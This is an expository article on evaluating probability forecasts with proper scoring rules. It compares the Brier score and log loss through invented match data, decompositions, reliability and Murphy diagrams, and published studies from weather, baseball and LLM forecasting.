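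Gneiting and colleagues mainly studied forecasts of quantities such as wind speed, for which a forecaster states a range of possible values. They simulated 10,000 numbers, each drawn from a bell curve whose centre kept moving. An ideal forecaster knew the centre every time. Another knew only the overall spread of the numbers, much as model C uses only the base rate. Both passed the usual test of calibration. The ranges they gave a 90% chance contained the number 90.0% of the time for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the other. But the ideal forecaster's ranges were on average 3.29 units wide, while the other's were 4.65. The ideal forecaster also had the better logarithmic score, 1.41 against 1.75, where lower is better.

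Bröcker proved a related result for any strictly proper score. Among all the forecasts that can be computed from a model's stated probabilities alone, the recalibrated version of the model has the best expected score. Model C's forecasts can be computed from model A's by ignoring the difference between 60% and 99.5%, so once A is recalibrated, C can't have a better expected score than A under any strictly proper score.

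This guarantee does not hold for miscalibrated forecasts. A model with better resolution can still score worse if its probabilities are far enough off, and which model ranks higher may depend on whether we use the Brier score or log-likelihood.

### Labels change the terms but not the total

The split between calibration and sharpness also depends on which side's win probability the analyst scores. In the invented data it is always the favourite's, while in many sports data sets it is the home side's.

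Suppose the favourite played at home in half of the close matches and half of the lopsided ones, and won equally often at home and away. The home side then won 15 of the 25 close matches in which it was the favourite and 10 of the 25 in which it was not. In lopsided matches it won 24 of 25 and 1 of 25. That makes 50 home wins in 100 matches, so the base rate falls from 78% to 50%. With the home side as the named side, the Brier split becomes:

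| | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0006 | 0.1108 | 0.2500 | 0.1398 |
| Model B | 0.0013 | 0.1108 | 0.2500 | 0.1405 |
| Model C | 0 | 0.0784 | 0.2500 | 0.1716 |

The Brier scores stay the same because giving the favourite 65% also gives its opponent 35%, and both forecasts have the same error. The log loss does not change either, since the probability of the actual result is the same under both labels. But the uncertainty has risen by almost half, and model C's resolution has risen from zero to 0.0784 even though its forecasts are unchanged. Those forecasts do identify the favourite, but when the named side is always the favourite, the label already gives that information, so it adds nothing to the model's resolution.

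Resolution figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same matches and the same labels.

Relabelling can also reveal a fault. Suppose home advantage mattered in the close matches, so that favourites won 18 of 25 at home and 12 of 25 away. They would still have won 30 of 50, so the split by favourite would not change. With home labels, however, model A's miscalibration would be 0.0078 instead of 0.0006, because home sides won more often than forecast, both as favourites and as underdogs. The resolution and uncertainty terms would offset the difference, leaving the total at 0.1398.

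The choice of baseline has a similar effect. Siegert points out that the base rate is often a poor baseline because a better simple forecast is available. When evaluating forecasts of European summer temperatures, Siegert replaced the long-term average with a forecast based on the previous year's temperature. This cut the measured resolution by almost half, from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees, without changing the reliability term.

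### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows where a model is miscalibrated. It plots the share of matches the named side won against the stated probability, with one point for each group of matches. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and a point below it means the named side won less often than the model predicted. Many diagrams add a histogram at the bottom to show how many matches are in each group.

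Model A has one point on the diagonal at 60% and another just below the diagonal, at a stated 99.5% and an actual 96%. Model B has one point at a stated 65% and an actual 60%, and another on the diagonal at 96%. Model C has a single point, on the diagonal. Murphy's miscalibration term is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, and his resolution term is the average squared vertical distance from the points to a horizontal line at the base rate.

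Comparing the expected total of wins with the actual total is a weaker check, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) explain in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*. A model that gave the favourites 70% in close matches and 86% in lopsided ones would predict the correct total of 78 wins, even though its probabilities were off by ten points in every match.

Points also miss the diagonal by chance. In an earlier paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend drawing consistency bands. The analyst assumes the forecasts are calibrated, simulates the results many times from the stated probabilities, and shades the region containing 90% of the simulated diagrams. A point outside the band is hard to attribute to chance.

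If model B's 65% were right, the favourites would win 30 or fewer of the 50 close matches about 27% of the time, so there is little evidence against it. If model A's 99.5% were right, two or more upsets in 50 lopsided matches would happen about 2.6% of the time. Both calculations, like the bands, assume that the matches are independent, which is doubtful here because the two upsets happened in the same event.

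### How bins change the split

The invented models each produce only one or two different probabilities. Real models usually produce a different probability for every match, so the analyst has to sort the forecasts into bins, and the terms then depend on the choice of bins.

An analyst could bin model A's forecasts in three ways. The first puts every forecast from 50% to 100% in one bin. The second separates close matches from lopsided ones. The third would give each forecast its own bin if the forecasts differed slightly in the sixth decimal place.

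| Bins | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Sum of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bin | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.1716 | 0.1719 |
| Close and lopsided | 0.0006 | 0.0324 | 0.1716 | 0.1398 |
| One bin per match | 0.1398 | 0.1716 | 0.1716 | 0.1398 |

With one bin, model A seems to have no resolution, and the terms do not add up to its Brier score. Siegert explains that the calculation replaces every forecast with the bin's average, 79.75%, so the terms add up to the Brier score of those averaged forecasts instead. With one bin per match, each bin's win rate is either 0% or 100%, so the model appears to have the highest possible resolution and very poor calibration, although its forecasts have hardly changed.

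Reliability diagrams can also look drastically different depending on the number of bins, even when each choice looks sensible. Dimitriadis and colleagues found this when they drew diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width.

The expected calibration error, popular in machine learning, averages the gaps between forecasts and win rates over bins and has the same weakness. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote in their later paper, warn that an arbitrary choice of bins lets an analyst "fudge results", on purpose or by accident.

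### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid having to choose bins by using isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting win rates provided only that they never fall as the stated probability rises. They call this approach CORP (consistent, optimally binned, reproducible, and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm).

The algorithm is simple enough to do by hand. It sorts the matches by stated probability and starts with each match as its own group, except that matches with identical forecasts share a group. Whenever a group has a lower win rate than the group before it, the algorithm merges the two and computes their joint win rate. It continues until no group has a lower win rate than the one before it.

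Here are eight matches, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

| Stated probability | 52% | 58% | 61% | 67% | 73% | 80% | 88% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalibrated probability | 0% | 50% | 50% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

The win at 58% comes before the loss at 61%, so these two matches merge at a win rate of 50%. The win at 73% and the loss at 80% also merge at 50%. That is below the 100% of the win at 67%, so that match joins them and the three share a win rate of 67%. The wins at 88% and 95% need no merging.

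The CORP diagram plots the recalibrated probability against the stated one, and its flat stretches are the bins. The analyst splits a score by using Siegert's subtraction with these recalibrated probabilities. The terms always add up exactly to the score, miscalibration and resolution are never negative, and the same recalibrated probabilities work for the Brier score, the log loss and any other proper score. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, CORP estimated the true win rates more accurately than fixed or adaptive bins at every sample size.

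CORP and Murphy's formula give identical Brier terms if the win rates already rise with the stated probabilities, as they do for models A and B. They differ when a model gets the order wrong. Suppose a model gave the favourite 96% in close matches and 60% in lopsided ones. Its Brier score would be 0.2688. Murphy's formula would give it the same resolution as model A, 0.0324, because both models separate the same groups. CORP would merge the groups at 78% and give it no resolution. CORP's answer suits most uses, since few people would expect a model's 96% to mean a smaller chance than its 60%. But the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that isotonic regression can give only suboptimal results when the true relationship is not increasing.

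Separating miscalibration from resolution shows why one solar-flare forecaster outscored another. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin because its miscalibration was only 0.007, compared with Trinity's 0.034. Trinity's forecasts were better at separating days with flares from days without them, with a resolution of 0.052 against 0.035, but its stated probabilities were further from the observed frequencies. Under the log loss, the Korean agency's infinite penalty comes entirely from miscalibration, and its resolution is a finite 0.085. When there are too many models for separate diagrams, Dimitriadis and colleagues plot each one as a point, with miscalibration on one axis and resolution on the other.

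### Recalibrating on other matches

An analyst can remove miscalibration after the fact by replacing each stated probability with the usual win rate for forecasts at that probability. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that, for every proper score, recalibration can reduce only the miscalibration term, so it cannot improve resolution. Of model C's Brier score of 0.1716, 0.1392 is the lowest score possible for a forecaster who knows only whether a match is close or lopsided, and 0.0324 is what model C loses by ignoring that difference. Recalibrating model C changes neither part.

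The analyst must learn the correction from matches outside the test set, because otherwise it always looks perfectly calibrated. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression has zero calibration error on the data used to fit it. For the same reason, *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that splitting a score on a sample overstates how much recalibration could improve it.

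Suppose that the three models had also forecast an earlier season of 1,000 matches, half close and half lopsided, in which the favourites won 310 of the 500 close matches and 475 of the 500 lopsided ones. The earlier season would teach the analyst to replace the probabilities of both model A and model B with 62% for close matches and 95% for lopsided ones, and model C's 78% with 78.5%. Applied to the hundred test matches, the corrections give:

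| | Brier score before | Brier score after | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1398 | 0.1395 | 0.4449 | 0.4215 |
| Model B | 0.1405 | 0.1395 | 0.4232 | 0.4215 |
| Model C | 0.1716 | 0.1716 | 0.5269 | 0.5270 |

Models A and B now give the same forecasts, because they always separated the matches in the same way. Their scores are slightly worse than the 0.1392 and 0.4205 they would get if their forecasts were set to the test matches' own win rates, which a fair test can't use.

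The size of the change shows how to improve a model. Model A's log loss falls by 0.0234, so its inputs were sound and only its probabilities needed correcting. Model C's log loss does not fall, and it can only be improved by giving it information that distinguishes one match from another.

A useful model can also score poorly if it is badly calibrated. In Niamey, rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate. But their resolution was 0.044, higher than that of two other methods that scored 0.234 and 0.232. After recalibration, the forecasts would have scored 0.200 and beaten both, although that figure is optimistic because it comes from the same 86 days.

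If recalibration makes a score worse, the usual suspects are too few matches in the fitting data or a change in conditions since then. Isotonic regression is especially risky with few matches. The eight-match example turned forecasts of 88% and 95% into 100%, and a single upset among such forecasts would make the log loss infinite. Logistic recalibration is safer because it estimates only two numbers, a and b, in

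ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(stated odds)

where the odds are p/(1 − p). A value of b below 1 reduces overconfidence by shrinking the odds, and no forecast strictly between 0% and 100% can reach either limit.

Recalibration is also worth checking after averaging several models because, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out, the average of perfectly calibrated forecasts is generally not calibrated. The analyst should fit the correction to the averaged forecasts and, in cross-validation, exclude the held-out event from the fit.

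## Why the two scores can rank the same models differently

Model B's error in close matches raises the Brier score more than model A's error in lopsided ones, but A's error raises log loss about nine times as much as B's. This happens because every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted sum of the losses of people who use the forecast to decide whether to act. Each person acts when the forecast probability is above their threshold c, and proper scores differ only in how much weight they give each threshold.

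### The loss at one threshold

Suppose a ticket costs c pounds and pays £1 if the named side wins. Someone who trusts the forecast buys the ticket if p is above c, so at a price of 70p they buy only if the forecast is above 70%. Compared with a person who knows the results in advance, they lose:

| | Side wins | Side loses |
|---|---|---|
| p above c, so they buy | 0 | c |
| p at or below c, so they do not buy | 1 − c | 0 |

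Other decisions take the same form if we choose units in which the two possible losses add up to 1. *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) gives the example of a storm forecast in a coastal town. A fisherman who goes out in a storm may lose his equipment or his life, while one who stays home unnecessarily loses only a day's catch, so he might stay home whenever the forecast is above 25%. A restaurant owner who cuts staff for a storm that never comes loses business, so the owner might cut staff only if the forecast is above 75%. If the forecast is 50%, the fisherman would stay home and the restaurant would keep its full staff.

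If the side's true probability of winning is q, buying the ticket has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not buying has an expected loss of q(1 − c). The first exceeds the second by c − q, so buying is better whenever the price c is below q. A forecaster who states q therefore leads every user to the better decision. A forecaster who states some other probability p misleads only the users whose ticket price c lies between p and q, and raises each one's expected loss by |c − q|.

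### Adding up the thresholds

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that a single method of comparing forecasters covers all proper scoring rules and all simple problems with two possible decisions. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, set out the mathematics. Let w(c) be the weight that a score gives to threshold c. If the side wins, everyone with a threshold of p or more has missed a profit of 1 − c. If it loses, everyone with a threshold below p has lost c. The penalties are therefore

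penalty after a win = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, from c = p to c = 1

penalty after a loss = ∫ c w(c) dc, from c = 0 to c = p

Any nonnegative weights give a proper score, provided the integrals are finite for forecasts between 0% and 100%. The score is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight.

The Brier score comes from giving every threshold the same weight, w(c) = 2:

after a win: ∫ 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²

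after a loss: ∫ 2c dc = p²

The 2 only sets the scale. Some authors use a weight of 1 and get half the Brier score.

The log loss comes from w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)). One factor cancels in each integral:

after a win: ∫ (1/c) dc = −ln(p)

after a loss: ∫ (1/(1 − c)) dc = −ln(1 − p)

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) tested this relationship numerically in a simulated betting game. The sum of the extra losses at all thresholds, weighted with these weights, matched each method's shortfall in log score to four decimal places.

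The weight in the log loss is lowest at 50% and grows without limit towards 0% and 100%:

| Threshold c | Weight in the Brier score | Weight in the log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 60% | 2 | 4.2 |
| 80% | 2 | 6.25 |
| 90% | 2 | 11.1 |
| 96% | 2 | 26.0 |
| 99% | 2 | 101 |
| 99.5% | 2 | 201 |

The weights below 50% mirror those above it, so 10% has the same weight as 90%.

The growth in the weights also explains why log-likelihood gives an infinite penalty when an outcome forecast at 0% happens. Everyone with a threshold above zero decided not to buy. Those with thresholds near zero each lose close to 1, and the weights there grow so fast that the weighted losses add up to infinity. In the Brier score, the weighted losses across all thresholds add up to 1.

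*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* also describes the log loss as spreading weight evenly over the log-odds of the threshold c, ln(c/(1 − c)). The log-odds rise by 0.20 between thresholds of 50% and 55% but by 1.75 between 94% and 98.9%, although both ranges are about 5 points wide.

Accuracy puts all its weight on the 50% threshold. Models A, B and C lead to the same decisions at that threshold, so they have the same accuracy. Buja and colleagues describe the Beta family of scores, which includes the log loss and the Brier score and approaches accuracy as the weight concentrates around 50%.

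### Why models A and B change places

Models A and B lead to different decisions only when a ticket costs between 60p and 65p or between 96p and 99.5p. Below 60p, users of either model buy a ticket for every favourite. From 65p to 96p, they buy tickets only for the lopsided matches, and at 99.5p or above they buy none.

Suppose the price is 63p. Model A gives the favourites in close matches a 60% chance, so its users don't buy tickets for those matches. Model B gives them 65%, so its users buy all 50 tickets for £31.50. The 30 winning tickets return £30, so model B's users lose £1.50. At any price of c pounds between 60p and 65p, model B's users lose 50(c − 0.60) pounds more than model A's.

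When tickets are 98p each, model A's users lose money, because the model gives the favourites in lopsided matches a 99.5% chance of winning and they buy 50 tickets for £49 and get back £48. Model B gives those favourites 96%, so its users don't buy. At any price of c pounds between 96p and 99.5p, model A's users lose 50(c − 0.96) pounds more than model B's.

Multiplying these losses by the weights, adding them up over the thresholds and dividing by 100 matches gives:

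| Thresholds | Better model | Its advantage in Brier score | Its advantage in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 65% | A | 0.0013 | 0.0027 |
| 96% to 99.5% | B | 0.0006 | 0.0244 |
| All thresholds | | A by 0.0006 | B by 0.0217 |

The users' losses are the miscalibration terms from the decomposition of the two scores. For each match in the affected group, B's error adds 0.0025 to the Brier score and A's adds 0.0012. In log loss, B's error adds 0.0054 and A's adds 0.0488.

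The Brier score penalizes B's error twice as much as A's because B's error misleads users over a wider range of thresholds, 5 percentage points instead of 3.5, and the loss grows larger within that range. On the log-odds scale, A's range is much wider than B's, 2.12 against 0.21. The average loss within each range is about the same on that scale, so log-likelihood penalizes A's error about nine times as much as B's.

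Both rankings are valid. Model A is the better choice for someone who buys tickets at 63p, and model B for someone who buys them at 98p, if the results are a fair guide to future matches. B's advantage depends entirely on two upsets, which could be bad luck for model A.

B can also beat A under a score that weights the extremes less heavily than the log loss does. One such score, from the Beta family, is halfway between the log loss and the Brier score, with weight 1/√(c(1 − c)). Under this score, B's error adds 0.0013 per match to its loss, averaged over the whole data set, and A's adds 0.0026.

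### The same trade-off in fitting a model

Many modellers choose a model's parameter values to get the best log loss on past data, while others minimise the Brier score. With enough data, both methods lead to the same values if the model can match the true probabilities. Otherwise, they usually lead to different values, because the two scores penalise errors differently.

Elliott and colleagues show this with a simulation of a million cases. In one design, an input x lies anywhere between 0 and 10, and the true log-odds of a "yes" are √x. The model wrongly assumes that they are θx, so that a single number, θ, has to do for all cases. Minimising the log loss gave θ = 0.43 and minimising the Brier score gave θ = 0.57. The resulting probabilities are:

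| Input x | True probability | Fitted by log loss | Fitted by Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 60.6% | 63.9% |
| 10 | 95.9% | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Compared with the model fitted by log loss, the model fitted by Brier score is closer to the truth in the doubtful case, but more overconfident and further from the truth in the nearly certain one. For a user with a threshold of 90%, the two models lead to different decisions in about one case in eight.

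Elliott and colleagues also found conditions under which the choice of score does not matter even when the model is wrong. The inputs and the true probabilities must be symmetric around the middle, and the model's overestimates and underestimates must balance. They consider these conditions quite restrictive.

### Two errors of the same size

Models A and B make their errors in different matches. The scores can also disagree about two forecasts for the same match.

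*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) compares forecasts that miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions. Both have the same expected Brier score, because it depends only on the squared distance from the true probability. The less confident forecast has the better expected log loss. This is the lower forecast when the true probability is above 50% and the higher one when it is below. At exactly 50%, the two tie.

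The threshold weights explain this result. If the true probability is 90%, a forecast of 95% misleads users with thresholds between 90% and 95%, where the weight in the log loss rises from 11 to 21. A forecast of 85% misleads those between 85% and 90%, where it is between 8 and 11. The table gives the expected penalty of several forecasts beyond that of the true 90%:

| Stated probability | Size of error | Excess Brier score | Excess log loss |
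|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5 points | 0.0025 | 0.0109 |
| 93% | 3 points | 0.0009 | 0.0062 |
| 94% | 4 points | 0.0016 | 0.0119 |
| 95% | 5 points | 0.0025 | 0.0207 |

If the true probability is 90%, a forecast of 94% is closer to it than one of 85% and has a better expected Brier score, but a worse expected log loss. Machete proved that the two scores always rank forecasts differently over some range. For any underconfident error, there is a smaller overconfident error with the same expected log loss, and the rankings differ when the overconfident error is between those two sizes. Here, that range runs from just under 94% to 95%. The proof assumes that the errors are smaller than the probability of the less likely outcome, which is 10% in this example.

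The log loss does not always favor the more cautious forecast. Machete shows that when two forecasts err on the same side of the true probability, the closer one does better on both scores. If the true probability is 90%, a forecast of 85% does better than one of 80% on either score, even though 80% is more cautious.

The direction of the effect also depends on the score. Under the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, Machete found that the more confident of two forecasts with equal errors scores better. The spherical score's weights, plotted by Elliott and colleagues, are highest at 50% and fall towards both ends. The Brier score has constant weights and lies between the spherical score and the log loss.

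The difference is largest when one outcome is very unlikely. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) considers a true probability of 0.1%, comparable to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. Under the Brier score, a 0% forecast has a better expected score than any forecast above 0.2%. For example, a 0.3% forecast has an excess Brier score of 0.000004, compared with 0.000001 for a 0% forecast. In log loss, the excess is 0.0009 for the 0.3% forecast and infinite for the 0% forecast.

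Serafini and colleagues say the two scores can rank the same models differently because the Brier score measures the absolute difference between two probabilities, while the log loss measures their ratio. If an event has a 0.1% chance of happening, a forecast of 0% misleads only people who would act on a chance below 0.1%, and they have a thousandth of the total weight in the Brier score. Sports forecasters face the same problem with the outsiders in a large tournament, most of whom have a very small chance of winning.

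### When the scores must agree

One model dominates another if its users lose no more than the other's users at any threshold. The Brier score, the log loss and all other proper scores then rank it at least as high, however they weight the thresholds.

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proposes checking for dominance by plotting each model's average loss against the threshold. The paper calls this plot a Murphy diagram because Allan Murphy had used similar ones for weather forecasts. Lower curves are better, and one model dominates another if its curve is never above the other's.

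For the hundred invented matches, some points on the three curves are as follows, in pounds lost over all 100 tickets:

| Ticket price | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50p | 11.00 | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| 62.5p | 12.50 | 13.75 | 13.75 |
| 78p | 8.16 | 8.16 | 17.16 |
| 98p | 2.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

For example, when a ticket costs 62.5p, model A's users buy tickets only for the lopsided matches. They lose 62.5p on each of the two upsets, or £1.25, and miss a profit of 37.5p on each of the 30 close matches that the favourite won, or £11.25. The total is £12.50.

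The curves for A and B cross, so neither model dominates the other, and their ranking depends on the weights. Users of model B do better than users of model C at prices between 65p and 96p and equally well at all others. B therefore dominates C, and every strictly proper score ranks B above C.

Model A clearly beats model C on both scores but does not dominate it. A's users lose money on tickets they buy at prices between 96p and 99.5p, while C's users never buy at those prices because C gives every favourite a 78% chance. A proper score that gave weight only to those thresholds would rank C above A. When two models' curves cross, some proper scores therefore rank them differently, but the Brier score and the log loss may still agree.

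When the loss is averaged per match and thresholds run from 0 to 1, the area under a model's curve is half its Brier score. For model A, the area is 0.0699, half of 0.1398. Dimitriadis and colleagues double all the losses so that the area equals the Brier score and the height at 50% equals the share of wrong picks, which is 2 × 0.11 = 22% for each of our three models. The log loss is the area under the undoubled curve after multiplying its height at each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)).

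An analyst needs to compare the curves only at the probabilities that either model stated and just below them, as Ehm and colleagues do. Between two neighbouring stated probabilities, no user's decision changes, so each curve is a straight line. If one line is above the other at both ends, it is above it throughout.

For models A and B, those probabilities are 60%, 65%, 96% and 99.5%. The curves meet at 60% and 96%. Model A is better by £2.50 over the 100 matches just below 65%, and model B is better by £1.75 just below 99.5%, so neither model dominates the other.

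Dominance is far from guaranteed in practice. Ehm and colleagues used artificial data, imitating an online survey about world affairs, in which ten forecasters each gave probabilities for 21 yes-or-no questions. Only three of the 45 possible pairs showed dominance. One forecaster had the lowest loss over a wide range of thresholds, but four others were each the sole best at other thresholds.

Forecasts of whether the United States economy was in recession, covering 186 quarters, are a clear case where the two scores agree. A survey of professional forecasters had a lower loss at every threshold than a statistical model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, so the survey must have had both the better Brier score and the better log loss. The difference in loss was distinguishable from chance mainly at low thresholds.

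The curves cross for the solar-flare forecasts. Trinity College Dublin's forecasts had the lower loss at thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean Space Weather Agency's had the lower loss above 50%. This fits with the Korean agency having the better Brier score but an infinite log loss.

*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) describes a simulation in which one forecaster dominates the others, but some proper scores do not show it. That forecaster made the best use of the available information, and the others distorted it or added noise. The best forecaster's curve was lowest at thresholds up to 50%. Above 50%, it coincided with a rival's curve because neither forecaster ever stated a probability that high. A proper score with weight only above 50% would be equal for the two, while every strictly proper score would be better for the best forecaster.

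Ehm and colleagues cite a proof that a forecaster who states the true probability given certain information dominates everyone who uses only that information or part of it. In the invented data, a model that gave the favourites 60% in close matches and 96% in lopsided ones would dominate A, B and C, because those models use no information beyond whether a match is close. But Ehm and colleagues note that real forecasts are hardly ever ideal in this sense. Two competing models also often each use information the other lacks.

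The guarantee applies to whichever losses the analyst compares, expected or observed. If one model's expected loss is no higher than another's at any threshold, its expected score is at least as good under every proper rule. In a small sample, chance can still make the observed curves cross. Jordan and Krüger's R package *murphydiagram* draws these diagrams, and *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization* (2017) covers formal tests of dominance.

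### Why forecasts between 20% and 80% rarely cause a disagreement

Two models can lead to different decisions in a match only at thresholds between their forecasts. If both models' forecasts are always between 20% and 80%, those thresholds are too. In that range, the weight the log loss gives each threshold varies only from 4 to 6.25, a factor of 1.6, so the log loss is close to a rescaled Brier score.

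Suppose all the forecasts lie between 20% and 80%, and we add up each model's advantages, with equal weights, over the thresholds where it is better. The Brier score favours the model with the larger total. The log loss can reverse that ranking only if the larger total is less than 1.6 times the smaller one, because its weights cannot change the ratio of the totals by more than that factor. Model A's total is 2.04 times model B's, so the two scores would have agreed about A and B if the same totals had come from forecasts in this range.

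Reversals within this range are possible, but they need a close contest. Suppose half of the matches have a true probability of 50% and the other half have 75%. One model is right about the 75% matches but gives 56% in the even ones. Another is right about the even matches but gives 80% in the others. The errors cost:

| Error | Excess Brier score | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 56% instead of 50% | 0.0036 | 0.00725 |
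| 80% instead of 75% | 0.0025 | 0.00738 |

The second model has the better Brier score, and the first has a very slightly better log loss. If the first model had given 57% in the even matches, its excess log loss would have been 0.0099, and the second model would have scored better on both.

An approximation from Buja and colleagues shows how quickly the scores diverge outside this range. For a small error, the excess penalty is about half the weight at the true probability q, times the squared error. The ratio of excess log loss to excess Brier score is therefore about 1/(2q(1 − q)), which is 2 when q is 50%, 3.1 at 80%, 5.6 at 90% and 50.5 at 99%.

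The approximation is inaccurate when the weight changes a lot between the true probability and the forecast. For model A's error in lopsided matches, it gives a ratio of 13, but the actual ratio is 40, because the weight rises from 26 at the true probability of 96% to 201 at the forecast of 99.5%.

Since the weight in the log loss is never below 4, the excess log loss is always at least twice the excess Brier score. A model whose expected log loss is within 0.01 of the best possible therefore has an expected Brier score within 0.005 of the best possible. But an expected Brier score close to the best possible doesn't guarantee an expected log loss close to the best possible. In the earthquake example, the forecast of 0% had an expected Brier score within 0.000001 of the best possible but an infinite expected log loss.

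## How often the rankings differ in published comparisons

In published studies that report both scores for the same forecasts, the two rankings range from identical to almost unrelated. A simple way to measure the difference is to count the pairs of forecasters that the two scores put in opposite orders. For the invented models, the scores disagree on one pair out of three, A and B. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs.

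### Identical rankings in baseball

Allen and Savala provide the clearest case of agreement. They used four baseball seasons, or roughly 9,700 games, to test their five fitted models, FiveThirtyEight's forecasts and a rule that always backs the home team.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 62.94% | 0.2254 | 0.6418 |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.15% | 0.2274 | 0.6492 |
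| Neural network | 62.13% | 0.2292 | 0.6500 |
| Support vector machine | 62.38% | 0.2303 | 0.6529 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 61.08% | 0.2347 | 0.6639 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 56.96% | 0.2420 | 0.6769 |
| Home team always wins | 53.15% | 0.4685 | 16.1820 |

All seven rows rank in the same order on both scores, so the rankings match on all 21 pairs. The order by accuracy is different. The support vector machine, a method that draws a boundary between wins and losses, ranks second on accuracy but fourth on both scores. It picked the winner in about 20 more games than the nearest-neighbour model did, but its probabilities were worse.

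The rankings agree partly because baseball games are hard to predict. A forecaster who gave the home team 53.15% in every game would have had a Brier score of 0.2490, and logistic regression improved on that by 0.0236. If its probabilities were calibrated, this improvement is its resolution, the mean squared distance of the probabilities from the base rate, so they typically lay about 15 percentage points from that rate (√0.0236 ≈ 0.154). Most of them would then have been between 20% and 80%, where the log loss is close to a rescaled Brier score.

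Even so, the agreement is less secure than it looks in the table, because a score that weights the thresholds differently could have reversed two of the rankings. If one model does at least as well as another at every threshold, its lead in log loss is at least twice its lead in Brier score, because log loss gives every threshold at least twice the weight. The nearest-neighbour model led the neural network by 0.0018 in Brier score but by only 0.0008 in log loss, so it must have done worse at some thresholds. The gradient-boosted trees must also have done worse than FiveThirtyEight at some thresholds, since they led by 0.0073 in Brier score but by only 0.0130 in log loss, which is less than twice as much.

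The forecast in the last row of the table gives the home team a 100% chance of winning every game, so its Brier penalty is 1 in the 46.85% of games that the home team lost and 0 in the others. Its log loss should be infinite, but the published figure is 16.18. That equals 0.4685 × 34.54, and 34.54 is −ln(10⁻¹⁵), so the software must have clipped the forecasts at 10⁻¹⁵. Clipping at 0.001 would have given 3.24, and clipping at the 64-bit precision that scikit-learn now uses would have given 16.89.

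The Brier score cannot exceed 1, although Allen and Savala write that neither score has a finite maximum. Log loss has no upper limit, so the same forecasts look far worse on it than on the Brier score. A fairer baseline is forecasting 53.15% for every game, which has a log loss of 0.691. FiveThirtyEight and all five fitted models beat it on both scores.

### Exam questions and weather forecasts

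In *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (2007), Bickel also found close agreement, but for multiple-choice questions. Over five years, 1,030 Stanford students took a 15-question exam and gave a probability to each of the four possible answers to every question. Bickel ranked the students by the log score and by the quadratic score, which orders people exactly as Brier's original score does. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.991 for the exam totals and ranged from 0.906 to 0.999 on individual questions.

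Individual students' ranks can change a lot even when the correlation is this high. On one question, a tenth of the students would have dropped by at least 21% of the places in the ranking if the exam had used the quadratic score instead of the log score. With four possible answers, the quadratic score depends on how a student spreads the remaining probability over the wrong answers, as in MacKay's example of a match that can end in a draw.

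When a question has only two outcomes, both scores rank forecasters identically on it, so Bickel's simulations give a correlation of exactly 1. Totals over many yes-or-no matches can still rank forecasters differently, as they do for models A and B.

Bickel also re-examined two experiments that Staël von Holstein published in 1970. In one, 72 people forecast stock prices in ten sessions, and the rank correlation between the quadratic and log scores was 0.864 after averaging over the sessions. In the other, 30 people forecast the weather, and the correlation was 0.876. Staël von Holstein concluded that the scores gave essentially the same rankings, but Bickel points out that switching from the log score to the quadratic score would have moved one of the 30 weather forecasters up 11 places and another down 9.

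The difference between the students and the weather forecasters may come partly from how each group was scored. The log score gave the students a strong reason to avoid extreme probabilities, which can make the two rankings differ, while the weather forecasters got feedback from the quadratic score. The groups also differed in size and task, so this explanation is only a guess.

### A reversal between two close models

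In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) found that the order of the top models reversed between the Brier score and log-likelihood. They trained five versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events such as election results and official announcements, each with a different strictly proper score as its reward. During training, each version forecast every question eight times and became more likely to produce answers that scored above the average of the eight.

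The rewards were the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two scores from the Beta family, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). Beta(2,8) gives most weight to low thresholds. Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight around 50%, and its weight at a threshold of 10% is less than a thousandth of its weight at 50%.

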